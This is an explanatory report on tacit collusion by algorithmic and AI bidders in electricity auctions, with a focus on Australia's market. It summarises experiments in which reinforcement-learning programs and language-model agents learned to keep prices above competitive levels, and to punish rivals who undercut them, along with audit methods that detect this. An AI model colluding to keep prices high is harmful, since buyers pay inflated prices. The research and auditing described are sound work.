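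Language models can also help build conventional bidders. In *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow for Real-Time P2P Energy Trading* (2025), language models write optimisation models whose solutions guide reinforcement-learning programs in local energy trading. The language models with advanced reasoning produced working code in every task. This could make custom-built bidders practical for companies that could never have justified a trading desk.

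## Tacit collusion between learning bidders

In the three-generator example, B can push the price to just under 70 euros by itself. For the price to go higher, B and C must both bid above 70. Suppose that A still bids 20, B and C both bid 150, and the operator splits the last 40 MW equally between tied bids. At a price of 150 euros, B earns 2,200 euros, compared with about 1,200 when it undercut C's bid of 70. C earns 1,600 instead of nothing, and A earns 7,800 instead of about 3,000 without changing its bid. Buyers pay 15,000 euros instead of about 7,000.

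B and C would not keep to this arrangement in a single auction. By bidding 149.99, C could sell all 40 MW and earn almost 3,200 euros, and B could earn almost 4,400 in the same way. The high price lasts only if each expects to lose more later than it gains by undercutting now. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects rivals to react if it undercuts. B's bid of 69.99 is not tacit collusion, because it is B's most profitable bid whether or not anyone reacts to it tomorrow.

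### When undercutting does not pay

Let *H* be a seller's profit per auction while the price stays high, *D* its profit in the auction where it undercuts, and *N* its profit per auction once its rivals have gone back to competing. As in Q-learning, γ is the weight on profit one auction later. If rivals compete forever after a single undercut, undercutting does not pay as long as

*D* − *H* ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · (*H* − *N*).

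The left side is the gain today and the right side is the discounted loss from the rivals' reaction. C would gain 1,600 euros once and lose 1,600 in every later auction, so a γ of 0.5 is enough to deter it from undercutting. B needs a γ of at least 0.69 because it would gain 2,200 but lose only 1,000 per later auction, since it can still undercut C at 70 and earn 1,200. At a shared price of 100 euros or less, B would earn no more by cooperating than by competing, so no γ would keep it from undercutting. *H*, *D* and *N* also depend on how the auction pays sellers, so the payment rule can make collusion easier or harder.

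Impatience is rarely an obstacle for the owner of a power plant. Someone who discounts profits at 10 per cent a year values a euro from the next five-minute auction at about a millionth less than a euro now. A slow reaction by rivals is a bigger problem. If they need *k* auctions to respond, the undercutter collects *D* in each of them, and the condition becomes

γ*ᵏ* ≥ (*D* − *H*)/(*D* − *N*).

For B the right side is 0.69. With a γ of 0.99, undercutting would be profitable if C took more than 37 auctions to react, which is about three hours in a five-minute market. Rivals may well react slowly, because their sales fall both when a competitor undercuts them and when demand drops. Frequent auctions and detailed public data, both of which Australia has, make it easier to tell the two causes apart.

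A bidding program can't punish a rival unless its state includes the results of earlier auctions. If its state includes only demand and fuel prices, it will bid the same whether or not a rival has just undercut it.

We can use the inequality to find which high prices could last, but not to explain how sellers would arrive at one of them without talking. In the example, many prices above 100 euros would satisfy the inequality.

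### The experiment behind the concern

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs could learn to collude tacitly by trial and error. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products, chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. Their profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

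The team then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or when γ was only 0.35, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting, equivalent to about eight years of auctions held every five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation. The bigger differences from electricity markets are that these sellers had unlimited capacity and that customers bought less when prices rose.

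### Four generators on a seven-node network

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for the same behaviour in a simulated electricity market. They adapted a seven-node network that an earlier study had designed as a small market where strong collusion was possible. Four generators with capacities of 35 to 42 MW serve a total demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Their costs are identical (20 euros per MWh), moderately different (10 to 30 euros) or widely different (1 to 40 euros). The team ran every combination of demand and cost with and without line limits, for a total of 18 settings.

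Each generator's program sets one number, the slope at which its offer rises above its true cost as output increases. A slope of zero is a truthful bid, and the steepest slope takes the offer roughly to the price cap of 4,000 euros. The programs store their recent bids and the results. They learn with TD3, a refined version of the actor-critic method DDPG, using a discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

Training lasted 100,000 market clearings per setting. The programs bid randomly in the first 4,000 clearings, and their random experiments faded out over the first 90,000. The team measured the results in the last 10,000.

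Without line limits, markups over the truthful price were modest and followed no clear pattern. This is as expected, because no generator is pivotal on an unlimited network. Any three of the four can supply at least 115 MW, which is enough to meet even the highest demand. With line limits, the markups were much larger, and they rose with demand and with the similarity of the generators' costs. Full lines give a generator market power even if it coordinates with no one, so the markups alone were not enough to determine whether the bidders were tacitly colluding.

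Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three settings for closer study, all with line limits. They looked for fairly stable prices, bids that were not simply stuck at the maximum, and at least one generator that could earn more at once by changing its bid. They then ran three tests on each:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their bids, made the deviation unprofitable and later returned to their old bids.
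- **Memory and foresight.** They retrained the programs with a very low γ and a much shorter memory, then forced the deviation again.
- **Short-lived gains.** Starting from the learned bids, they let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, over and over. Under tacit collusion, the first to switch should gain initially and end up worse off than before.

| Setting | Rivals' reaction to the forced deviation | Reaction without memory and foresight | Profits when all chase immediate gains |
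|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, wide cost differences | All three lower their bids, then return | None | Rise, then mostly fall below the learned level |
| Low demand, moderate cost differences | Two react strongly, one hardly at all | None | Rise, then fall below the learned level for everyone |
| Medium demand, wide cost differences | No clear reaction, and the deviator keeps its gain | None | No such pattern |

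The paper concludes that both low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion and that the medium-demand setting shows ordinary market power. Spare capacity may explain the difference. Rivals can punish a generator only if they have unused capacity to take its sales, and they have more of it when demand is low.

The evidence for collusion is weaker than three passed tests suggest, mainly because of the second test. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected short-sighted programs with little memory to bid more competitively, but the programs' bids did not systematically fall. They count the test as passed because the punishment disappeared, but programs with so little memory could hardly have reacted to the past. If programs that cannot punish bid about as high as programs that can, punishment is probably not the main reason for the high prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that transmission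 line limits support part of the markup.

The market was also unusually easy to coordinate in, because demand, costs and the network never changed within a setting. Any change in prices therefore had to come from another bidder. In a real market, heatwaves and plant failures also change prices, and a bidder can mistake their effects for a rival's new strategy.

During training, each program's critic could also use joint market information that independent companies would not share, so the experiment doesn't show what separately trained bidders would do. The extra information didn't necessarily exaggerate the result, since better-informed critics led to lower profits in one of the simulations by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues.

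Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked the most suspicious of the 18 settings, so the two positive results out of three can't be taken as a rate for all 18. They also report no repeated runs from different random starting points. They call their results an alarm bell, not conclusive evidence, which seems fair.

### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

A seller that maximises only its current profit will often lower its price when a rival does, so a lower bid after a rival's price cut is not always a punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured this effect in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues and found that such a seller matches 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's cut. A reaction counts as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut loses money. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not compare the reactions they observed with such a benchmark, so some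 of the apparent punishment could be ordinary competition.

Tran and Yu's test copies a running market and forces one agent in the copy to cut its price by, say, 10 per cent for one period, while the original continues undisturbed. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any later difference should come from the cut. Tran and Yu checked the test on agents instructed to punish. It detected the punishment when the agents could see what their rivals had done, but missed it when they could see only the total of all orders.

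One of the two markets is the pricing game, and the other is a standard model of financial trading in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. These traders' large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would trade less than competitors would, much as colluding generators would withhold output.

Most of the trained agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In reinforcement learning, each agent played groups of eight sessions under the same conditions, and training strengthened the choices that earned more than the group's average. The untrained model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit. What it learned in the pricing game depended on its training partner:

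| Training partner | Profit when paired with its own copy | Response to a 10% price cut | Result for the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Near competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A rival that copies its last price | 1.50 times competitive | None | Gains 39% of one period's competitive profit |
| A rival that often undercuts | 1.49 times competitive | Matches the cut in full | Loses 18% of one period's competitive profit |

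The agents in the last two rows charged the same price, twice their cost, in nearly every period, but only those trained against a cheating rival defended that price when undercut. Those trained against a copying rival had learned that undercutting was unprofitable for them. They had never met a rival that cut its price first, so they had not learned to respond, and any rival could have undercut them at a profit.

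Even that defence was weak. The last row describes one of nine training runs, only four of which produced pairs that enforced a high price. A bidder could still profit by cutting its price by up to 5 per cent, but it lost money if it cut by 20 per cent.

None of the language models learned to start a price war without help, although a war would have stopped the cheat and earned them more than matching its cuts. Each Qwen3-0.6B agent tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one response out of ten, all four agents learned to start one, but three did so only in situations like those where it had been forced. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to start price wars without help in 49 of 50 runs, though they had 30 times as much experience.

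Language models without such training rarely punished a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu judged that only one of nine price-setting models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did so. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full and reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B also responded to a cut by lowering its price more than its own profit required, but so did a version of it whose objective covered only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent but did not retaliate. A bidder's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it would react to a rival.

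In the trading market, no language model punished a rival for deviating unless told to. Q-learning programs in the same market came close to the cartel outcome at the standard noise level, but none reacted when another deviated. They had stopped placing large orders after random price movements made some of those orders look unprofitable. Electricity prices are also noisy, so a program could learn to withhold output in the same way without taking its rivals into account.

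These results come from two stylised markets without power lines or capacity limits. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. A more capable model might try a price war without being forced to. The most transferable finding is that two pairs of agents can produce identical prices and profits even if only one pair would defend them.

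### How much depends on the algorithm

Most evidence of collusion between programs comes from Q-learning with a table, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little sign that companies widely use this method to set prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares it with two methods that use neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing strategy itself in small steps.

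In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, pairs of Q-learning programs ended up about 60 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits. DQN pairs reached about 10 per cent and PPO pairs stayed near zero. Prices tended to be lower still when DQN competed with PPO. Both methods quickly earned more than Q-learning programs trained beforehand, which gives companies a reason to choose them.

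This is reassuring for markets that resemble the game. Deng and colleagues also tested sellers with limited capacity, but the more expensive seller in their game sells nothing even when the cheaper one is at capacity. In an electricity auction, the operator would need the more expensive seller to meet the remaining demand, and that need creates market power. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also used a neural-network method, and their programs learned to charge high markups once lines were full.

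A regulator can't judge the risk of tacit collusion just by knowing which training method a company uses. Tran and Yu got three different outcomes from the same model and training method by changing the rival. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites experiments in which seemingly harmless changes to a language model's prompt substantially altered how far prices rose.

### Coordination or failed exploration

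Researchers disagree about what even the original Q-learning results show, partly because they define collusion differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any learned price above the competitive level, although it notes that collusion in the strict sense is narrower. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the usual distinction between genuine collusion, in which such a scheme sustains the high price, and spurious collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

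Suppose B and C are Q-learning programs that both bid 150. C last tried a bid of 149 early in training, when B was still bidding at random and happened to bid lower, so C's table gives 149 a low value. Its entry for 150 is correct, at 1,600 euros. As C experiments less, it stops trying 149 and never learns that the bid would now earn 3,160 euros. B may be stuck for the same reason. The price stays high even though neither program is using a strategy that punishes the other.

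Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that programs in a simulated market for batteries quickly learned to trade as if they were colluding, even when given only past prices and their own payoffs. They show that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* describes related mechanisms. When programs rarely experiment, their estimation errors can become correlated and keep their prices moving together. Near-monopoly prices can also emerge if one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue.

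In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that high prices can arise even where collusion is impossible by design. They argue that programs learn genuine collusion in some cases and fall into spurious collusion in others, depending on how, and how much, they explore. The difference matters, according to their 2020 paper, because companies would soon drop programs that are bad at maximising profit, so only genuine collusion would be a lasting concern.

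That argument is weaker than it looks, because the company would first have to notice the problem. A program that earns 1,600 euros an hour looks like a success, especially if it would earn no profit under competition. The mistake is easier to find in electricity than in most markets, because where bids are public, a company can use its rivals' past bids to calculate what a different bid would have earned. If the company then switches to a more profitable bid, a high price should collapse if it lasted only because the programs had failed to find such bids, but it could survive if the programs punish rivals for undercutting.

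Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then tested the finished strategies with learning switched off. They confirmed that, in 92 per cent of pairs, the rival's punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable. But the punishment didn't deter the best deviation, because a program that planned a series of prices around its rival's reactions could earn 17.5 per cent more on average.

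Other results also fit poorly with a punishment scheme. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the other cut its own price in 94 per cent of pairs, just as it did after an undercut. That isn't decisive, because a rule that reacts to every departure from the usual price can still deter undercutting. Stronger evidence comes from a test against a scripted rival that would keep its price high until undercut and then compete forever. In that test, 77 per cent of the programs undercut the rival within four rounds.

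The return to high prices was also weak evidence, because pairs with randomly filled tables went back to exactly their old prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. The programs had adapted to their training partners rather than learned a strategy that would work against others.

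These tests make the strong reading of the 2020 experiment hard to defend, but they don't show that its result was pure accident. Single price cuts do lose money, and in five pairs that the researchers trained with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had also found that mismatched partners coordinate again after tens of thousands of rounds of further learning. All these findings concern Q-learning with 15 prices. No one has yet tested the electricity bidders of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou as rigorously.

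### What bid records can show

Suppose a regulator sees B and C bidding 150 hour after hour and knows their costs. It can rerun the auction with C's bid at 149.99 and find that C would have earned twice as much. Ordinary market power is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a seller using only its own market power would have taken the extra profit. If the regulator ran the same check on B's bid of 69.99, it would find no other bid that would have earned B more.

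The calculation can't distinguish coordination from failed exploration, because C gives up the same 1,600 euros in either case. The two differ in what B would have done next, which B never had to do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) builds on a related proposal to run a statistical test on data from a seller's own pricing algorithm. Such tests use regret, the extra profit that a seller would have made with different prices. They can flag a seller that isn't competing as hard as it could, which may be enough for a regulator that mainly wants lower prices but may not be where the law requires proof of coordination.

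For batteries, the calculation may not establish even that much, because the regulator must first estimate the value of the stored energy, and an error in that estimate looks the same as forgone profit.

Unplanned events, such as a plant failure, a mistaken bid or the arrival of a new competitor, can reveal more because the record shows how the other bidders reacted. If they are coordinating, they should respond to an undercut more strongly than their own immediate profit justifies, and the undercutter should lose money. If the high price comes from failed exploration, they may not react, or they may react in ways that don't protect it. The regulator should also look at what happens after a rival raises its bid, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same fall and recovery whether a bid moved up or down.

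A correlation between one seller's price and its rival's last price is not enough to show punishment. Using a language model instructed to care only about the current period, Tran and Yu reproduced a correlation that an earlier study had taken as evidence of punishment. Among their agents that did enforce a high price, prices hardly ever moved, so there was nothing to correlate. Electricity demand changes constantly, which gives a regulator more reactions to study but also more innocent explanations for each one.

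*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) extends the method of re-clearing auctions with altered bids, using real bids from Australian batteries. It calculates how each change would affect the battery's own profit and the profits of other batteries that use the same software. Eschenbaum can then test whether the actual bids are better explained by maximizing the battery's own profit or the group's combined profit. Few other markets allow this test, because a researcher would first have to estimate how customers respond to prices. The method can show that a battery's bids also raise its rivals' profits, but it can't show whether the cause is a threat of punishment, shared software or something else.

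If the regulator can test the bidding programs directly, it no longer has to wait for a revealing event. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing each company's program and recording what it would charge in every possible situation. The results form a map of where prices go next from any starting point. In a competitive market, most situations should lead straight back to the usual price, whereas under collusion many should first pass through the same few low-price situations, which serve as the punishment.

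Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three measures of this structure correlated with how collusive the profits were, with absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67. The auditor can calculate them without information on costs, demand or past prices. However, the measures track high profits rather than deterrence, and they can miss permanent punishment. In a smaller game with a complete list of equilibria, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained a high price protected by the threat of competing forever.

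The map is also practical only for small problems. The Q-learning programs had 225 possible situations, whereas an electricity bidder may take in demand, forecasts, line limits and battery charge. For such a bidder, Tran and Yu's forced deviations are more realistic because they test only the situations that matter. Electricity regulators would have an advantage, since the system operator already has the market-clearing software. They would still need a working copy of each company's bidder and have to repeat the test whenever a company retrained it.

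## Automated battery bidding in Australia

Much of the evidence on automated bidders in a real wholesale market comes from Australia's National Electricity Market. Batteries there depend on bidding software, and the regulator publishes the rebids that contributed to extreme prices, along with their times and the companies' stated reasons. The market has five regions (Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania), each with its own price. In 2025–26 the price cap was A$20,300 per MWh.

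### Ten price bands and five-minute settlement

After the deadline the day before, a company can move capacity between its ten price bands but can't change the prices. A battery has another ten bands for charging. Suppose a 100 MW battery has offered all its capacity at $300, and its next bands are at $3,800 and $20,000. It can move 80 MW to $3,800 a few minutes before dispatch, but it can't offer any at $2,000 because it has no band at that price.

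Tesla (2026), which sells a bidding program called Autobidder, told the Australian government that the price bands constrain algorithms. The bands make it hard to undercut a rival by one dollar, because a company has to pick the right price a day ahead. But they do little to prevent withholding, which requires only one low band and one high one.

The rules require a company to rebid as soon as practicable after it learns of a material change in conditions. Late rebids are controversial because rivals may have no time to react. But most batteries use late rebids to move capacity into lower price bands so that the market operator will dispatch them, according to Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025), an industry analysis.

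In October 2021, Australia's electricity market began paying plants the price in each five-minute interval, which removed one reason to misreport costs. The operator already dispatched plants every five minutes, but it had paid them the average of the six prices in each half hour. If the price was $15,000 per MWh in the first interval and $60 in the other five, every plant that ran in that half hour received $2,550 per MWh. After a spike, a plant with a cost of $500 per MWh could therefore bid far below its cost and still make a profit.

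### Counting the bids

Modo Energy estimates that the number of energy bids rose from 5,000 a day in 2021 to 30,000 a day in 2025. Official AER figures support this, showing 12 million energy bids in 2025, or about 33,000 a day.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bids | 1.3 million | 12 million |
| Bids for frequency services | about 5.5 million | 68 million |
| Rebids by batteries, all markets | 2.6 million | 49 million |
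| Registered generating units | 295 | 420 |
| Bids per unit | 23,000 | 189,000 |

Most bids are for frequency services, in which plants and batteries are paid to stand ready to correct the grid's frequency. In the energy market, batteries submitted 73 per cent of bids in 2025, up from 29 per cent in 2021. Coal, gas and hydro plants together submitted fewer bids than in 2021.

These figures count bids by technology and don't distinguish software from human traders. The AER says that software makes the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable plants, but a precise count may be impossible. Neoen owns several of Australia's largest batteries. Its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) argues that many bids combine automated processes with human input, so labelling each one as automated or manual would be misleading.

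The number of rebids is also a poor measure of strategic behaviour. A new forecast can change when a battery is scheduled to charge or discharge, and therefore how much power it can offer for the rest of the day. Fluence says that its Mosaic system can send the operator a new set of availabilities every five minutes, and that most battery rebids include such updates. It also says that many batteries rebid less often than usual on several volatile days in June 2025. It attributes this to traders restricting the price bands that the software could use, which would mean that people took more control when the most money was at stake.

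Modo Energy found that batteries that rebid more often did not capture a larger share of the available revenue. Their share depended more on good forecasts. In Germany's continuous intraday market, by contrast, recalculating every second paid off. Speed probably brings less reward in Australia because the auction clears every five minutes.

### Why the rule-maker's staff worry about collusion

In July 2024, staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) wrote a paper on the risk of algorithmic collusion, and the commission published it in September 2025. The staff argue that the market has most of the features that make collusion easier, though they do not report any. One company's electricity is the same as another's, consumers hardly react to the wholesale price, and a new plant can take more than three years to connect. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 per cent of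 the power in 2023.

Competitors also interact often, because they compete for dispatch every five minutes. They already did so before 2021, so the staff overstate the change when they say that five-minute settlement raised the number of interactions from 48 to 288 a day.

Their argument about information is stronger. Every five minutes, AEMO publishes a new dispatch forecast and data on network limits. Some companies sell software that uses this data to closely estimate competitors' expected output for the rest of the day. After a rebid, a bidder can see how their expected output changes and whether its own plant now sets the price. It can also pay to use an offline copy of AEMO's dispatch software. These data and tools make undercutting easier to detect and punish.

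In the staff's example of the danger, generators each withhold 10 per cent of the capacity in their seven cheapest bands, so a more expensive offer sets the price. The staff call this strategy extremely low-risk because each generator risks only a small part of its sales.

Suppose a generator with a cost of $40 per MWh sells 500 MW at $80 and makes a profit of $20,000 an hour. If it and its rivals all withhold 10 per cent and the price rises to $120, it sells 450 MW and makes $36,000. If it withholds alone and the price doesn't move, it makes $18,000, so the failed attempt costs it $2,000 an hour. If it sells its full 500 MW while the others withhold, it makes at most $40,000.

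The temptation to cheat is therefore small compared with the gain from cooperating. The right side of the earlier condition for slow reactions is only 0.2, so with a γ of 0.99, rivals could take 160 auctions (more than 13 hours) to respond and cheating still wouldn't pay. For generator B in the earlier example, the limit was 37 auctions.

However, withholding 10 per cent can also be profitable without cooperation. If withholding its own 50 MW raises the price by more than $4.44, the generator earns more than $20,000 even if no rival withholds capacity. A regulator that sees small quantities missing from the low-priced bands can't tell from this alone whether the cause is collusion or ordinary market power.

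The staff recommend publishing only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently. Their examples include delaying the release of past bids and publishing only the network limits that are currently binding or violated. They cite research by Byrne and de Roos on petrol stations in Perth, where tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57 per cent between 2010 and 2015. Public data on every station's prices helped the companies coordinate.

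Publishing less data would have drawbacks. Battery operators need good forecasts to save energy for the hours when the grid needs it most. Large companies learn about the market from their own plants, so a loss of public data would probably hurt small entrants more. A company can also use past bids to discover that its program missed a chance to profit by undercutting a rival, and outsiders can use them to test for coordination. Delaying the release of bids would preserve both uses, so it is the more attractive of the two examples.

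### South Australia on 2 July 2025

On the evening of 2 July 2025, South Australia could import little power. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity prices above $5,000 per MWh* (2025), planned work had closed one of its two links to Victoria and reduced the other's capacity from 600 MW to between 80 and 154 MW. Wind farms produced about 41 MW, a tenth of their output on the previous week's evenings. Between 7 and 11 pm, the half-hourly price exceeded $5,000 per MWh seven times and reached $11,711 per MWh.

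Very little power was missing. Companies offered about three quarters of their capacity below $5,000, and the operator needed between 1 and 71 MW more. A modest rebid could therefore decide whether the price was high. Eight companies made rebids that contributed, including these five:

| Rebid | Plant | Capacity moved | Old price | New price | Needed from offers above $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
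| 5.38 pm | Vena Energy, Tailem Bend Battery | 41 MW | $899 | $20,300, or withdrawn | 21 MW at 9.05 pm |
| 7.11 pm | Neoen, Blyth Battery | 110 MW | $3,782 | Above $9,610 | 27–29 MW at 7.20 and 7.25 pm |
| 7.22 pm | AGL, Torrens Island gas plant | 20 MW | $176 | $20,300 | 19 MW at 7.30 pm |
| 7.22 pm | Iberdrola, Lake Bonney Battery | 24 MW | $432 | $13,431 | 19 MW at 7.30 pm |
| 9.18 pm | Engie, Pelican Point gas plant | 70 MW | Below $3,411 | Above $14,515 | 26 MW at 10.05 pm |

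Neoen's rebid was the largest. If the 110 MW had stayed at $3,782, the operator would not have needed any offer above $5,000 at 7.20 pm. The same was true in nine other five-minute intervals that evening, counting a further 20 MW that Neoen moved at 9.19 pm.

Neoen had a reason to do this whatever its rivals did. If Blyth itself had supplied the missing 28 MW for five minutes, the 2.3 MWh would have earned about $8,800 at the old price and at least $22,400 at the new one. Generator B gains in much the same way by bidding just below C.

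The higher price may also have been an honest estimate of opportunity cost. Neoen said it was saving charge for higher prices expected at 10 pm. The half hour ending at 10 pm was the only one between 7 and 11 pm with an average price below $5,000, so the forecast was apparently wrong, but Neoen may still have believed it. At 9.19 pm the company reported that the battery's charge was close to its limit, which fits a real shortage of stored energy.

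The other companies' rebids don't look like a joint plan either. They all had the same forecasts and could see the same shortage. At 9.41 pm Engie moved 30 of its 70 MW back down to $551 because the price was lower than forecast.

It is unclear how much of this was automated, because the records don't show whether a person or software chose the prices. Vena Energy's explanations include forecasts to the cent and the time of an alert, so software probably wrote them. Neoen's explanation reads more like a trader's note.

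The evening's high prices added $18 per MWh to South Australia's average price for the quarter. Contract prices for that quarter rose by 9 per cent but fell back within three weeks, as there were no further spikes in the energy market.

### Two companies and a one-second service

A more likely case of coordination appeared later that month in a much smaller market, which pays batteries and other fast devices to stand ready to lower the grid's frequency within one second. South Australia had to supply this service itself while work on a power line left the region at risk of being cut off from the rest of the grid.

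The operator needed about 101 MW on average when prices were high. AGL owned 124 MW of the registered capacity, Neoen 120 and seven other companies about 90 between them. Neither AGL nor Neoen was pivotal alone, but they were jointly pivotal, like generators A and B in the three-generator example.

They were also the only companies with offers above $5,000. One or the other set the price in all 215 high-priced intervals, which fell on nine days in July and August. Rebids contributed to the high prices in 29 per cent of these intervals. The companies had placed most of their high offers at least a day ahead, so a ban on late rebids would have made little difference.

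On 16 August, for example, the operator needed 99 MW on average, and offers below $5,000 covered only 89 MW. Neoen had capacity at $20,299 and AGL at the cap of $20,300, so Neoen usually made the last sales. AGL had priced about 80 MW at the high level and was probably selling only about 25 MW. With a slightly lower price the next day, AGL could have taken Neoen's 10 MW and sold 40 per cent more at almost the same price. But on 17 August, Neoen set all 46 high prices.

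A company that competes for every sale would not have given up those 10 MW. But AGL didn't punish Neoen for undercutting it. AGL may have been content to let Neoen set the price, since it also received $20,299 for its own low-priced offers. The Australian Energy Regulator attributes the high prices to the two companies' dominance and does not allege collusion.

On 17 August the accumulated prices triggered a safety rule that capped the price at $600 for a week. The service cost $47 million that quarter, nearly all of it in South Australia. The AER reported that smaller suppliers offered more capacity in the following quarter and costs were low again. The added competition removed the problem without anyone having to establish the two companies' intent.

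### Lower prices with more batteries

These episodes occurred in 2025. The Australian Energy Regulator reported in August 2026 that battery capacity grew from 2.2 to 6.1 GW that year, while the average price fell in every region.

| Region | 2024, per MWh | 2025, per MWh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | $127.73 | $95.00 | −26% |
| New South Wales | $150.43 | $118.77 | −21% |
| South Australia | $132.50 | $113.91 | −14% |
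| Victoria | $101.09 | $94.68 | −6% |
| Tasmania | $101.81 | $100.33 | −1% |

The decline continued in 2026. In the second quarter, prices were 42 to 64 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the number of half hours priced above $3,000 fell from 83 to 6, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026). In the third quarter, South Australia's average price was $76, down from $124, according to the regulator's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends*.

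These averages don't show how automated bidding affected prices, because new wind and solar farms and a mild winter also lowered them, and prices might have fallen further if companies had bid more competitively. The batteries' own offers are better evidence. In early 2024, 90 per cent of their charging offers were below zero, meaning they would charge only if paid to take power. Two years later the share was 68 per cent. Over the same period, batteries offered most of their new discharge capacity below $300. They were offering to buy power at higher prices and sell it at lower ones, as we would expect if they were competing with each other.

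Shortages can still occur as more batteries are added. On 21 and 22 June 2026, cold weather, weak wind and limited imports pushed South Australia's price as high as $20,300. Batteries ran low on charge and their operators withdrew capacity, while the operators of some gas plants raised their offers.

Competition is also much weaker in the evening than on average. In 2024–25, Queensland needed its largest supplier to meet demand at 6.30 pm on 70 per cent of days, compared with 1 per cent at noon. NewsBase, citing AEMO, reports that batteries set the evening peak price nearly 40 per cent of the time in late 2025, up from less than 5 per cent a year earlier.

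When supply is tight, a battery's bids seem to depend on whether its owner has other plants. The AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025. When supply was tightest, the two whose owners had no other plants offered 60 per cent of their capacity below the market price, while the five in larger portfolios offered 35 per cent. An owner with several plants may keep a battery in reserve in case another plant fails, but it also earns more from its other plants if holding the battery back raises the price. The AER found a similar difference in Victoria but no clear one in Queensland or South Australia.

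*Charge, Discharge, Dominate*, a commentary in RenewEconomy, describes another way for an owner of both batteries and other power plants to gain. The owner can empty its battery just before a shortage, so that the battery has no power to supply when the price spikes and the owner's other plants earn more. In the commentary's count of high-priced intervals in which rebids played a part, batteries appeared in nearly as many as any other technology in late 2024, despite having less than 3 per cent of capacity. That count partly reflects how often batteries rebid. Even if the commentary is right, the owner doesn't need help from its rivals, and a human trader could follow the same plan.

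Overall, the AER found no sign of sustained market power, though it thinks that some portfolio bidding may reflect market power at particular times.

### The practitioners' reply

In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power doubts that tacit collusion will occur in this market. Battery owners set their own limits on what the software may do, and their goals differ. Some supply retail customers, some have sold their output under long-term contracts, and some are paid to support the network. Programs with different objectives are less likely to settle on the same high price.

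Some of Kelly's other reasons are weaker. He says that a battery can profit by breaking away from the others, but so can a member of any cartel, and tacit collusion depends on deterring such breaks. He also says that software companies have no wish to build a colluding program, but the simulated bidders learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it. Finally, he argues that the market may be too complex and have too many participants for collusion. In the one-second service, however, nine companies took part, and the operator could not do without both of the largest.

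Fluence, a software company, says that its bidding program forecasts prices and then optimises within set limits, unlike the reinforcement learning in the collusion experiments. If so, learned punishment is unlikely in today's systems, though the people who set the limits could still coordinate. Tesla, which also supplies bidding software, sees concentrated ownership as the real concern and supports independent checks that different owners' algorithms operate independently. Both companies have a commercial interest in making these claims, but they would be unlikely to make them if they expected an inspection to disprove them.

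Shared software is a separate risk. Fluence's system supports 11 GW of Australian wind, solar and battery capacity. The AER warns that a common program could treat several customers' plants as one block. Modo Energy found that batteries with the same software can earn very different revenues, which is mild evidence that the software isn't treating them as one block.

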